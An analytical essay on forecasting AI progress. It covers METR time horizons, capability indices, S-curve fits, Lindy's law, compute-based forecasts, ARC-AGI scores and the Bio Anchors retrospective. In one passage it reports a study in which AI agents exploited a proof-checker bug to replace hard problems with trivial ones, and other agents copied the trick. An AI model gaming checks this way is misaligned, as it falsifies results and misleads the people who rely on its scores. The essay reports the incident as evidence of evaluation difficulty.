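Progress looks much more gradual on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), where scores have risen in a nearly straight line, by about 15 points a year. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI's internal version of the index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025.

The two measures are compatible. Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR has tested, five ECI points correspond to one doubling of the 80 percent horizon. A gain of fifteen points a year is therefore three doublings, or an eightfold increase in the horizon. The invented example below starts with a model at 140 points and follows it for three years. The last column uses METR's formula with β = 0.86.

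| Year | ECI | 80 percent horizon | Success on a 25-hour task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 140 | 1 hour | 20% |
| 1 | 155 | 8 hours | 60% |
| 2 | 170 | 64 hours | 90% |
| 3 | 185 | 512 hours | 98% |

Progress is linear in the second column and exponential in the third, and in the last it flattens as the score nears 100 percent. Forecasters describing the same models could therefore report steady gains, exponential growth or a benchmark that has reached its limit.

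Small differences on the linear scale become large ones on the exponential scale. Over three years, a gain of 14 points a year lengthens the horizon about 340-fold, while a gain of 16.4 points a year lengthens it about 920-fold.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that benchmark scores, horizons and indices all distort ability too much to show whether AI is speeding up or hitting a wall. To judge this, a forecaster needs a scale on which one more unit always means the same amount of improvement, as one more degree Celsius always means the same amount of warming. If Lewis is right, the shape of a curve shows how the measure behaves and may show little about ability.

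Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested part of this worry. Using METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks, they estimated how hard each task was for the AIs, instead of assuming that difficulty rises by the same amount whenever the time humans need doubles. They found that difficulty rises fairly evenly over most of the range but hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes. An AI that can do 3-minute tasks is therefore close to doing 30-minute ones, while going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, also a tenfold increase, takes a much larger gain in ability.

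Their curve predicted success on held-out tasks better than METR's approach. The estimates changed most for AIs with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, roughly the GPT-4 generation, and some moved outside METR's 95 percent intervals.

Nguyen and Fithian say they do not dispute the exponential trend. When they plotted their estimates of ability directly, without converting them into minutes, the points almost coincided with METR's published horizons on a logarithmic axis. METR's chart therefore seems to track ability on these tasks well, even where its labels in minutes are wrong. But the labels matter to a forecaster who extends the line to a month or a year, because longer tasks could bring another flat stretch or a steep one.

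### An S-curve through 15 models

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026), Ge, Bastani and Bastani instead fitted an S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max. They put the curve's bend, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025.

An S-curve reaches half its ceiling at the point where its growth starts to slow. The fit puts that point in mid-2025, when the best models had time horizons of about two hours, so it implies that progress would level off at around four hours.

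The S-curve matched the data closely, with a mean squared error of 27 compared with 340 for METR's exponential, but the comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. They measured errors in minutes and fitted their S-curve to minimise those errors, while METR fitted its exponential to minimise errors in the logarithm. Squaring errors in minutes gives almost all the weight to recent models. A curve that gives GPT-2 one minute instead of two seconds is wrong by a factor of 30 but adds only about 1 to the sum of squares, while missing GPT-5's 137 minutes by a tenth adds 188. The S-curve also has one more adjustable parameter, and neither curve was tested on models outside the data used to fit it.

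Their second model treats an AI model's horizon as the product of two technologies, the base model and the training that teaches it to reason, each with its own S-curve. The base curve bends in November 2024, shortly after the first reasoning model came out, and the reasoning curve bends in June 2026. Because the two multiply, rapid growth in reasoning can hide a plateau in the base models. Ge and colleagues prove that a product of several such curves grows exponentially at first and flattens after the last bend. On this view, exponential growth lasts only as long as researchers keep finding new technologies of similar importance.

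The paper's stated aim is "not to establish a rigorous forecast of our own" but to show how fragile the existing forecasts are, and it calls continued exponential growth plausible. Its abstract is less careful, and says that the data do not support exponential growth even in the shorter term.

Later models far exceeded the simple S-curve's four-hour ceiling. Opus 4.6, released in the month the paper appeared, had a horizon of about 12 hours, and Mythos Preview's was at least 16 hours. METR had changed its tasks in the meantime, which raised GPT-5's horizon from 137 to 214 minutes. Raising the ceiling by the same ratio gives about six hours, half of Opus 4.6's horizon.

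The two-part model is harder to judge from the AI models of early 2026, because its projection stays close to METR's original trend until July of that year. Those AI models exceeded both projections. A horizon of 110 minutes in April 2025 that doubled every 207 days would have reached about six hours a year later, or nine after the same adjustment for the new tasks. The data therefore counted against a slow exponential as well as an early plateau.

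### Why early data hide a ceiling

The failure of one S-curve doesn't show that there is no ceiling. An S-curve and an exponential that start together are related by

S = L × E / (L + E)

where E is the exponential's value, L is the ceiling and S is the value on the S-curve. With a ceiling of 100 hours, the two compare as follows.

| Exponential | S-curve | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.99 hours | 1% |
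| 10 hours | 9.1 hours | 9% |
| 25 hours | 20 hours | 20% |
| 100 hours | 50 hours | 50% |
| 400 hours | 80 hours | 80% |

When the exponential gives 10 hours, the S-curve gives 9.1. That difference is too small to detect in METR's data, where the error bars on each model are wide and one correction moved some values by twice that amount. Errors common to all the models would partly cancel in comparisons between models, but the estimates for the newest models depend on a handful of long tasks that barely affect the estimates for older ones.

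Suppose a forecaster can recognise a gap of 20 percent between an S-curve and the exponential it initially follows. The gap reaches that size when the S-curve is at a fifth of its ceiling. If no such gap has appeared at a measured horizon of 16 hours, the forecaster can rule out only ceilings below about 80 hours, or two working weeks, and can't distinguish a ceiling of 200 hours from one of 20,000 or from none. The warning also comes late, because with a doubling every four months, only eight months pass between the first recognisable gap and the bend.

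Calculating the ceiling from early data doesn't help, because small measurement errors change the answer a lot. If the exponential gives 10 hours and the newest model is measured at 9.1, the formula gives a ceiling of 100 hours. A measurement of 8.5 would give a ceiling of 57, one of 9.5 would give 190, and one of 10 or more would give no ceiling at all. METR cites this instability and the lack of any visible slowdown as reasons for not fitting a logistic curve to the trend. Both are good reasons to prefer the simpler curve as a description of the past, but a forecaster can't use them to determine how far it will continue.

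### Alexander's appeal to Lindy's law

Scott Alexander accepts that every exponential eventually levels off, but denies that this helps anyone predict when. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), he collects examples of forecasters who predicted a plateau too early. The United Nations kept predicting that falling birth rates would stabilise, but in many countries they kept falling. Year after year, energy forecasters expected the growth of solar power to flatten, and it didn't. His top example is Ge and colleagues, who fitted a curve that the next AI model exceeded.

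His examples include one trend that did stop. The airspeed record rose through three or four generations of engines, each of which improved quickly and then hit its limits. The last generation reached about 3,500 kilometres an hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for a faster one. Ge and colleagues propose a similar pattern for AI, in which successive S-curves look like one long climb until no new one begins.

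Alexander thinks the best way to forecast a trend is to understand what drives it. For anyone who lacks that understanding, he recommends Lindy's law, the rule that a process will on average last about as long again as it already has. He dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old, and puts the chance that the trend lasts less than two more years at 22 percent.

The figure comes from a simple formula. If a trend has lasted t years and its lifetime follows a Pareto distribution, the chance that it ends within the next y years is

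1 − (t / (t + y))^α

With t = 7, y = 2 and α = 1, the chance of an end within two years is 2/9, or 22 percent. But with α = 1, seven years is the median remaining life, and the mean is infinite. If "on average" refers to the mean, α must be 2, and the chance rises to 40 percent.

The starting date matters at least as much. Developers have been multiplying their training compute since about 2010, but METR's fastest doubling time comes from a trend that starts in 2024.

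| Trend starts in | Age in 2026 | Chance of a break within two years, α = 1 | With α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 16 years | 11% | 21% |
| 2019 | 7 years | 22% | 40% |
| 2024 | 2 years | 50% | 75% |

A forecaster who relies on the four-month doubling time should use something near the bottom row, because that pace is new. Someone who claims only that AI will keep improving at some rapid rate can use the rows above. Combining the recent pace with the age of the older trend would overstate how long that pace is likely to last.

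Lindy's law also assumes that we observe the trend at a random moment in its life. But people began to argue about AI's growth once spending on it had become enormous, and a trend that depends on growing spending may be nearer its end by then. Airspeed shows how badly the rule can do. When the current record was set in 1976, powered flight was 73 years old, and the formula with α at 1 would have given a less than 3 percent chance that the climb would end within two years. One failure doesn't refute a rule about probabilities, but an engineer who knew the limits of the engines would have made a better forecast.

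The 22 percent covers any change in the shape of the trend, including the kind of speed-up that METR reports at Anthropic, so it is not the chance of a plateau alone. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) notes METR's caution that growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make that speed-up look more exceptional than it is.

Alexander's argument is a good reply to people who say only that exponentials always end, but it gives much weaker support to any particular forecast. With α at 1, the trend has an even chance of lasting another seven years. If the horizon doubles every four months, it would grow in that time from 16 hours to more than 16,000 years of human work. A forecaster would want some reason to think that the causes of the trend can last that long before giving this outcome even odds.

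### Forecasting from compute instead of dates

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model those causes directly. They assume that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, and that better methods come from experiments, which also need compute. If ideas get harder to find, methods improve at a steady rate only while the compute for experiments keeps growing.

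Compute and horizons both grew at roughly constant rates from 2019 to 2025. Under these assumptions, the growth rate of the horizon must then be proportional to the growth rate of compute:

growth of horizon = c × growth of compute

where c is a constant. If compute grows half as fast, each doubling of the horizon takes twice as long. The date itself has no effect, and the exponential appears on METR's chart only because developers increased their compute exponentially.

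To test this, Whitfill and colleagues compared models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were built with the same methods, so differences between them show the effect of compute alone. On logarithmic axes, the relation was close to a straight line over about four tenfold increases in compute, though it flattened slightly at the top. Part of the flattening arose because Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, and correcting for this improved the fit.

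The slope was about 0.45, so a developer that went from a $1 billion training run to a $10 billion one with the same methods would lengthen its model's horizon about 2.8-fold. If it also used ten times as much compute for experiments and waited for the resulting improvements in method, the gain would be closer to tenfold, since OpenAI's total research compute and its models' horizons have grown at nearly the same rate.

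Whitfill and colleagues then used OpenAI's projection of its spending, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. This moves the projected date for a month-long horizon at 50 percent success from 2029 to 2033, and delays the same horizon at 80 percent success by seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them falls in the slow period.

Those dates are extrapolated from the models of 2025 and are too late if METR's newer measurements are right. The table below applies the same reasoning to a horizon of 16 hours in April 2026. It assumes that the horizon doubles every four months, that a working year is 2,000 hours, and that compute growth halves at the start of 2028.

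| Horizon | No slowdown | Compute growth halves in 2028 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month of work | mid-2027 | mid-2027 | none |
| 1 year | mid-2028 | early 2029 | 7 months |
| 10 years | autumn 2029 | spring 2031 | 20 months |
| 100 years | late 2030 | mid-2033 | 33 months |

These dates illustrate the mechanism and are not predictions, because nobody has measured a horizon of even a month. They show that if progress is faster before 2028, a slowdown would not delay the nearer milestones but could still delay the distant ones, which a forecast of superintelligence depends on.

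The model could be too optimistic. Whitfill and colleagues also fitted a version in which each increase in compute brings a smaller gain than the last, and the delay for a week-long horizon grew from two years to seven. That version matched the two model families slightly better, though the researchers call the evidence for it weak.

The model could also be too pessimistic, because it assumes that compute for experiments, rather than research labour, limits progress in methods. This rules out a feedback loop in which AI researchers improve their successors without more compute. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving compute growth then cuts horizon growth by about 45 percent instead of 50. Adding AI researchers could change much more. Anthropic's acceleration, which METR does not attribute to faster compute growth, is hard to reconcile with horizon growth being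 strictly proportional to compute growth. But METR cautions, according to Infobae, that the index behind that finding covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the improvement.

A forecaster with a model of what causes the trend can check compute and horizons separately and notice this kind of conflict, which a trend line alone would not reveal. If compute growth slows in 2028 and horizons keep doubling every four months, Whitfill and colleagues' account is wrong, and something other than additional compute is driving progress.

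## Whether the measured scale reaches general superintelligence

Even if developers keep funding further scaling, time horizons keep doubling and scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) keep rising, a forecaster still has to say what time horizon or ECI score would correspond to superintelligence.

If scores keep rising, critics who predict that the scaling curve will flatten are wrong. But critics who think the curve measures something other than general intelligence agree with proponents that scores will rise, so more scores of the same kind can't settle their disagreement.

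### Where superintelligence would be on the line

No ECI score marks superintelligence, and researchers disagree even about how to define AGI, the nearer milestone. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026), Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, sort definitions of AGI by which tasks count and by whether the system must already be able to do them or only be able to learn them. They want a definition to describe something possible, be consistent and allow measurement, and they find a fault in every popular definition they examine. OpenAI's, for example, requires systems to outperform people at most economically valuable work, which nobody can measure without an ever-growing set of tasks.

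Goldfeder and colleagues also deny that human intelligence is general. Many people consider Magnus Carlsen the best chess player ever, but he is good only by human standards and plays badly compared with chess software. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected that this confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. In their view, a brain can learn anything computable if it has enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answer that real people have limited amounts of all three and can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

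The forecast doesn't depend on the word "general", though the critics may be right about it. A system that outdid people in every field people care about would have most of the predicted consequences, even if it failed at countless problems that nobody needs to solve. The definition matters more for forecasting dates. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance may be so loose that existing systems already meet them.

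*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, defines superintelligence unusually concretely. It uses AGI for a system at about the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, while a superintelligence has to beat large groups of experts in virtually every field. As a rough standard, a superintelligence should outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and do so in a tenth of the time. The experts are limited to the technology of 2010, because with unlimited technology they could build a superintelligence to do the job.

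Twenty thousand people working 2,000 hours a year for ten years put in 400 million hours. On METR's scale, a horizon of 16 hours would have to double about 25 times to reach that, which would take about eight years at four months per doubling. But nobody could check that a model had reached that horizon, because timing people on just one such task would cost $40 billion at $100 an hour. METR's tasks are also jobs for one person, so the scale may not apply to work that thousands share.

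### Measuring beyond the human level

Most AI tests depend on people who can already do the task, because someone has to write the answer key or establish how long the task takes a person. Testers need a substitute for these people when AI exceeds the human level. Genewein and colleagues call this the Evaluation Problem. They think it could stall AI progress, because developers also need measurements to train better models.

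A scale with no human ceiling does exist on paper. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, two members of the group, proposed in 2007 to score an agent by

score = sum over all tasks of 2^(−K) × V

where V is the agent's expected reward on a task and K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the task. Each extra bit halves a task's weight, so simple tasks count most. The sum covers every task that a computer could set, and the human level has no special place in it. However, no computer can calculate the score, because no general method finds the shortest program.

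In some fields, practical scales already extend past the human level. Chess programs get their ratings from games against each other, and a computer can check a formal proof that no person could have found. Genewein and colleagues suggest more contests of this kind, as well as pairs of systems in which one sets problems for the other. How to combine these into a finite test of general ability, rather than a list of separate skills, remains unsolved.

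AI systems can also cheat automatic checks. In a case study that Genewein and colleagues describe, AI agents at a simulated mathematics conference had to prove increasingly hard conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a problem with a trivial one, and others copied the trick, though some reported it. If the problems were beyond human ability, people would find it harder to notice that a perfect score was false.

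The group's "abstraction barrier", an idea from its member Alexander Lerchner, is a more fundamental worry. Today's models learn mainly from human-written text, which uses concepts people had already worked out. Models may become extremely fast and well informed within those concepts without being able to form new ones. Genewein and colleagues imagine training a modern model on the usual amount of text, but with only pre-Newtonian scientific knowledge in it. They think it very unlikely that the model could reason its way to general relativity. If they are right, models pass benchmarks quickly because the benchmarks test what people already know, and that speed is a poor guide to how models will perform beyond existing knowledge.

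But no person who had read only those books would have reached general relativity either; it took a whole society more than two centuries, with instruments and experiments. A fairer comparison would be with many copies of a model that can run experiments and learn from each other's results. Genewein and colleagues accept that such a collective might become superhuman even if each copy stayed near the human level. DeepMind's AlphaZero is also a partial counterexample. It reached superhuman strength at chess and Go by playing against itself, without studying human games, so it must have found useful patterns that nobody had taught it. But the rules of those games determine who has won, and few sciences have such an easy way to check results.

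### Checkable work and open-ended research

A computer can quickly check whether an attempt at a game, proof or program succeeded, which makes these tasks convenient for both tests and reinforcement learning. Developers therefore train models most intensively on the kind of work that is easiest to test, and test scores can rise much faster than ability at other work.

AI has made remarkable progress on work whose results can be checked. Genewein and colleagues mention a batch of hundreds of AI-written mathematical manuscripts, many with proofs that a computer can check, and a system that found nearly a thousand security holes in the Linux kernel and drafted patches for them.

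Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work that no program can grade. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data that a certain type of model expects. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 got six days, $3,000 worth of model use and extra computing time for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

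They rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. The agents had handled the engineering well, fixing crashing machines and running hundreds of experiments, although nine of eleven collaborators surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The agents also started with ideas much like those of the human researchers, but they dropped their most ambitious ones within ten hours, after weak tests on small datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed. When AI reviewers criticised the drafts, the agents mostly added caveats.

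More money for longer reasoning would not have helped, because both agents finished with over half of their $3,000 unspent.

Two papers are a small sample. The graders also knew that an AI had written the results, and they had their own answers to the same questions. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol reproduced nearly all the failures, but Kirgis and colleagues have not yet tested newer models such as Opus 5. Anonymous peer review would not necessarily be more reliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the results implied that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review had been repeated. A developer can also submit many AI-written papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

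Research judgement may itself become checkable. A separate copy of the agent, shown only the finished paper, rejected it in all fifteen rounds and raised many of the human experts' criticisms. If such a reviewer can recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts as a training reward. But both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate. Testing it on good papers as well would show whether it can tell them from bad ones.

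Rising scores on mathematics and code don't answer this objection. A developer deciding whether to spend $10 billion instead of $1 billion can use existing curves to estimate the gain on a coding test, but has no such curve for research judgement. Repeating the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues with each new generation of models would start to provide one. Kirgis and colleagues don't know how much AI development needs open-ended research. If most of that development consists of improving a known metric, AI could greatly speed it up while remaining poor at choosing research directions.

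Work in other fields depends on physical processes that take time however quickly a model thinks, such as chemical reactions and a drug's effects on patients. A better researcher might need fewer experiments, and simulations could replace some of them. Human experts face the same delays, so the delays don't prevent a machine from surpassing them. They do make its ability harder to measure, because a tester can score a program within minutes but may need years to learn whether a medical idea works.

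### Chollet's definition and the ARC-AGI tests

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that skill is the wrong thing to measure, even on a perfect sample of tasks. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Leaving out some weights, each task contributes

difficulty of generalising / (prior knowledge + experience)

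to a system's score. Suppose a person and a program know equally little about a card game at the start and end up playing it equally well. If the person needed 20 hands and the program 20 million, their skill is the same but the person is far more intelligent by this definition.

Chollet's definition of intelligence complicates forecasts based on scaling. Larger training runs normally use more text, which counts as additional experience, so a model can score higher on every test without becoming more intelligent in his sense. To become more intelligent, it has to get better at learning unfamiliar tasks from little experience.

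Chollet did not claim his definition of intelligence was the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that everything people mean by intelligence reduces to efficient learning, but accepts that efficient learning is one sign of it.

His paper introduced a set of puzzles now called ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Most people find this fairly easy, but language models improved slowly at it as they got larger. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, reported in December 2024 that scores had risen from 0 percent with GPT-3 to 5 percent with GPT-4o. An early version of the reasoning model o3 then scored 76 percent, or 88 percent with far more compute. In 2026 Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98 percent at about 50 cents per puzzle.

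Methods other than scaling also produced good results. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes "refinement loops", in which a system proposes a solution to one puzzle and improves it using feedback. Some networks with only 7 million parameters, a ten-thousandth of Chinchilla's size, achieved competitive results without pretraining. Such networks can do little besides the puzzles, which supports a complaint in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* that the tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

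ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the grid pairs with small games that come without instructions. The player has to explore, work out the rules and the goal, and plan. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions it takes. ARC Prize tested the games on about 500 members of the public, and people can solve every game. The best of the leading models scored about 0.5 percent at launch, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30 percent in July.

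According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, GPT-6 Astra then got two very different scores in September under two harnesses, the programs that connect a model to the games. The Standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations.

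| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at the lowest reasoning setting with the adapter than at the highest setting without it. So most of its failures under the Standard harness seem to come from losing track of earlier reasoning rather than from being unable to work out the games.

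Astra's 62.7 percent is the right figure for comparing it with other models, because GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent came from the same harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, wrongly compared Sol's score with Astra's 99.9 percent. OpenAI had already shown how much similar features affected Sol's score in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The adapter is arguably fairer for comparing Astra with people, because people remember what they were thinking from one move to the next. ARC Prize nevertheless believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games under the Standard harness.

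With the adapter and maximum reasoning, Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96 percent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure. The result is strong evidence against the claim that models of this kind can't learn unfamiliar tasks efficiently.

The action count covers only what happens during the game. Chollet's definition also counts prior knowledge and experience, and Astra had a vast amount of training before its first move. People also start with an advantage, from evolution and childhood, but there is no agreed way to compare the two. ARC Prize does not call Astra AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most real-world problems. Without comparable models trained on different amounts of compute, outsiders also can't tell how much of Astra's improvement came from higher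 spending, so they can't estimate how much a tenfold increase would improve a model's ability to learn.

### How quickly hard tests fall

Scores on Epoch AI's FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, rose about as quickly as scores on the ARC tests. The best model solved about 5 percent of the problems when the set launched in July 2025, and Astra solved about 98 percent of a corrected version in September 2026, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

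| Test | Early score | Later score | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% | 98% | about 2 years |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 5% | 98% | 14 months |
| ARC-AGI-3, Standard harness | 0.5% | 62.7% | 6 months |

Anyone who predicted that AI would not pass one of these tests for a long time was wrong. That record should make people doubt similar predictions about the next hard test.

A high score on one test of "general" learning is weak evidence of generality, because it may not carry over even to another test from the same organisation. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 98 percent on ARC-AGI-1, but its preview version scored only 0.37 percent on ARC-AGI-3 when that test launched. The harness probably explains part of the gap but hardly all of it, since even tripling the lower score would bring it to only about 1 percent.

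The scores that models get on new tests, before developers have had time to work on them, are a poor measure of generality. Designers usually choose tasks that current models fail, so these first scores stay low even as models become more general. A better method would draw tasks at random from real jobs and keep them all, including the ones that models find easy. If first scores kept rising with each new random sample, that would be evidence that models were becoming more general across those jobs.

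### LeCun's case for a different kind of model

LeCun believes that language models will keep improving without reaching human-level intelligence. He grants that they are becoming very good at writing code and will find many uses, but says this is "not going to lead to human-level intelligence at all", in remarks quoted in The News International's *Yann LeCun’s ‘world model’ AI vision challenges LLM road to superintelligence*. Better coding scores are therefore consistent with his view. He left Meta in late 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion to build an alternative to language models.

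Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports an April lecture in which LeCun explained what he thinks current AI systems lack. He said they are "completely helpless when it comes to the physical world" and that almost none of the AI agents people are building can predict the results of their own actions. He wants to give them a world model, which predicts how an imagined action would change the current state of the world. A system with a good world model could try out plans before acting. It would have to learn from video and other noisy data as well as text.

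Astra's play on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against the broader part of this claim. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games in a compact notation and used them to plan. When ARC Prize let it run code, it wrote a program for one game that compared its predictions with what happened. So a language model built and used a working model of a small world. But the games were simple and predictable, while LeCun is mainly concerned with the messy data that cameras and robots produce.

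In late November LeCun again argued that training on written text alone can never produce human-level intelligence, and supported this with a calculation, according to Sina's *杨立昆：仅靠文本训练AI永远无法达到人类水平智能* (2026). In one version he has used in talks, a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and receives about 2 million bytes a second through the eyes, or roughly 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large language model trains on nearly as much data, about 30 trillion tokens of text at 3 bytes each, which is far more than anyone could read in a lifetime.

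The calculation shows that children receive a great deal of data that text leaves out. It doesn't show that intelligence requires this data, because people blind from birth develop normal intelligence without it. Much of the visual data is also repetitive, since one moment looks nearly the same as the next. A limit on learning from text need not limit scaling, because developers also train models on images, audio and video.

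Scott Alexander replies in Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that AGI could arrive soon even if it needs a new kind of method. The transformer appeared nine years ago, so Lindy's law gives a 25 percent chance of an equally important invention within three years. It gives the same chance of an invention as important as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, within about five years. Developers could then scale up the new method quickly because they already have the chips. The developer in the running example could reuse a cluster built for a $10 billion language model.

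These dates are rough even for Lindy's law. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010. In 1976, nine years after the 1967 landmark, the rule would have given an even chance of another by 1985. He argues, plausibly, that progress should be faster now because many more people work on AI. His claim that a new method would probably continue from where language models stop, and at the same rate, is more speculative, because a system that learns mainly from video might start far behind language models at mathematics and code.

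LeCun is cautious about his own approach too. He told the Brown audience that, at the very best, researchers might be convinced within five years that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence, but they would not have reached it. According to Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026), he said in June that building better language models was one possible path but "kind of a slow way". This is milder than calling it a dead end.

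Genewein and colleagues agree with part of his diagnosis. They report a fairly broad consensus that the current combination of pretraining, further training and longer reasoning is not enough for human-level AGI. The missing pieces include the ability to keep learning after training and to make reliable decisions in changing situations. They think researchers may be able to add these to existing models, but they don't rule out that a completely different design will be needed.

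LeCun's objection is therefore strongest against a forecaster who expects the same methods to reach superintelligence with more compute. It is weaker against one who extends a trend over time, because that trend already includes gains from inventions such as long reasoning. The second forecaster assumes that researchers will keep making comparable inventions at about the same rate, and that at least one will supply what LeCun thinks is missing.

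## How past forecasts on both sides have turned out

People have been extrapolating AI progress long enough that some of their forecasts can be checked, but almost none of those concern AGI itself. Most of the predicted dates for AGI are still in the future, and Sarma and colleagues note that the field has no resolved AGI forecasts against which to judge its probabilities. Researchers can still check a forecast's assumptions, and its predictions about benchmark scores, revenue and other things that have since been measured.

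### Cotra's biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, published the most influential compute-based forecast of its time. She asked how much compute it would take to train AGI and when developers would have that much. To answer the first question, she combined five guesses, which she called "biological anchors". Some were based on estimates of the human brain's computing power, with different assumptions about how far ahead the AI would have to plan. The highest was based on all the computation that animal nervous systems had performed during evolution. She then projected the growth of effective compute and got a median date for AGI of around 2050.

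In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), Scott Alexander compares Ajeya Cotra's inputs with later data. He uses a 2025 report card by John Crox, who took his figures from Epoch AI.

| Growth per year | Cotra's forecast | Epoch AI's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Physical compute | about 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Better methods | 1.3-fold | 3-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

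Most of the error in Cotra's forecast is in how fast methods improve (the second row). If AGI is twelve tenfold increases in effective compute beyond GPT-3, roughly the distance Alexander has in mind, reaching it takes 22 years at Cotra's rate and 12 at Epoch AI's. Replacing only her rate of improvement in methods with Epoch AI's shortens the 22 years to 13.

Cotra had warned that she spent less time on this input than on any other. She relied mainly on the image-recognition study that found efficiency doubling every 16 months, or growing 1.7-fold a year. She then assumed slower progress towards AGI, because researchers can optimise for a narrow test more easily than for general ability. Alexander thinks the study's task, matching a 2012 model called AlexNet, was easy and that researchers had already found most of the savings on it. He thinks the best language models still had plenty of room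 to improve.

Crox also put the newer figures into Tom Davidson's 2023 extension of Cotra's model, which allows for AI speeding up AI research. Its median date moved from 2043 to 2030. Alexander concludes that Cotra got nearly everything right and that one bad parameter ruined the result.

He is right about the growth rates, but nobody can check the other half of the model, the amount of compute that AGI requires. He calls Cotra's date wrong because informed people now expect AGI much sooner, but those people could also be wrong.

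Other critics think the requirement was always a guess. *Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that multiplying rough guesses can work. If each of five guesses is off by a factor of two in a random direction, the errors partly cancel and the product is usually off by less than a factor of five. But the post argues that this fails if one guess has no connection to reality, and that averaging it with others doesn't help. It takes the evolutionary anchor, over 90 percent of which comes from nematode worms, as a sign that the whole procedure had gone wrong. Alexander answers that the extreme anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changes the forecast date.

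A reader of the retrospective questioned a second number, and Alexander passed on the objection in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 422*. Cotra had assumed that the algorithms of 2020 were about 2.5 orders of magnitude less efficient than the brain. She based this partly on comparisons of dialysis machines with kidneys and solar panels with leaves, which would have produced much the same estimate 20 years earlier or later. Still, 2.5 orders of magnitude take only two and a half years at Epoch AI's growth rate, so even a large mistake here would move the predicted date less than the mistake about methods did.

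In the comments at Astral Codex Ten, one reader suspected that social pressure had determined Cotra's answer, and that she would have adjusted something else if her first result had looked absurdly early. Alexander replied that only one suitable study of algorithmic progress existed, which left her little freedom. The reader pointed out that her 2022 update shortened her timeline through about five other changes, so the model did have room for adjustment. The exchange shows that one model could produce many defensible dates, though it can't settle the question of Cotra's motives.

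### *AI 2027* and its authors' moving dates

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes how AI might take over AI research and reach superintelligence during 2027. At the time, its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, considered 2027 the most likely year, but his median for the intelligence explosion had already slipped to 2028, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*.

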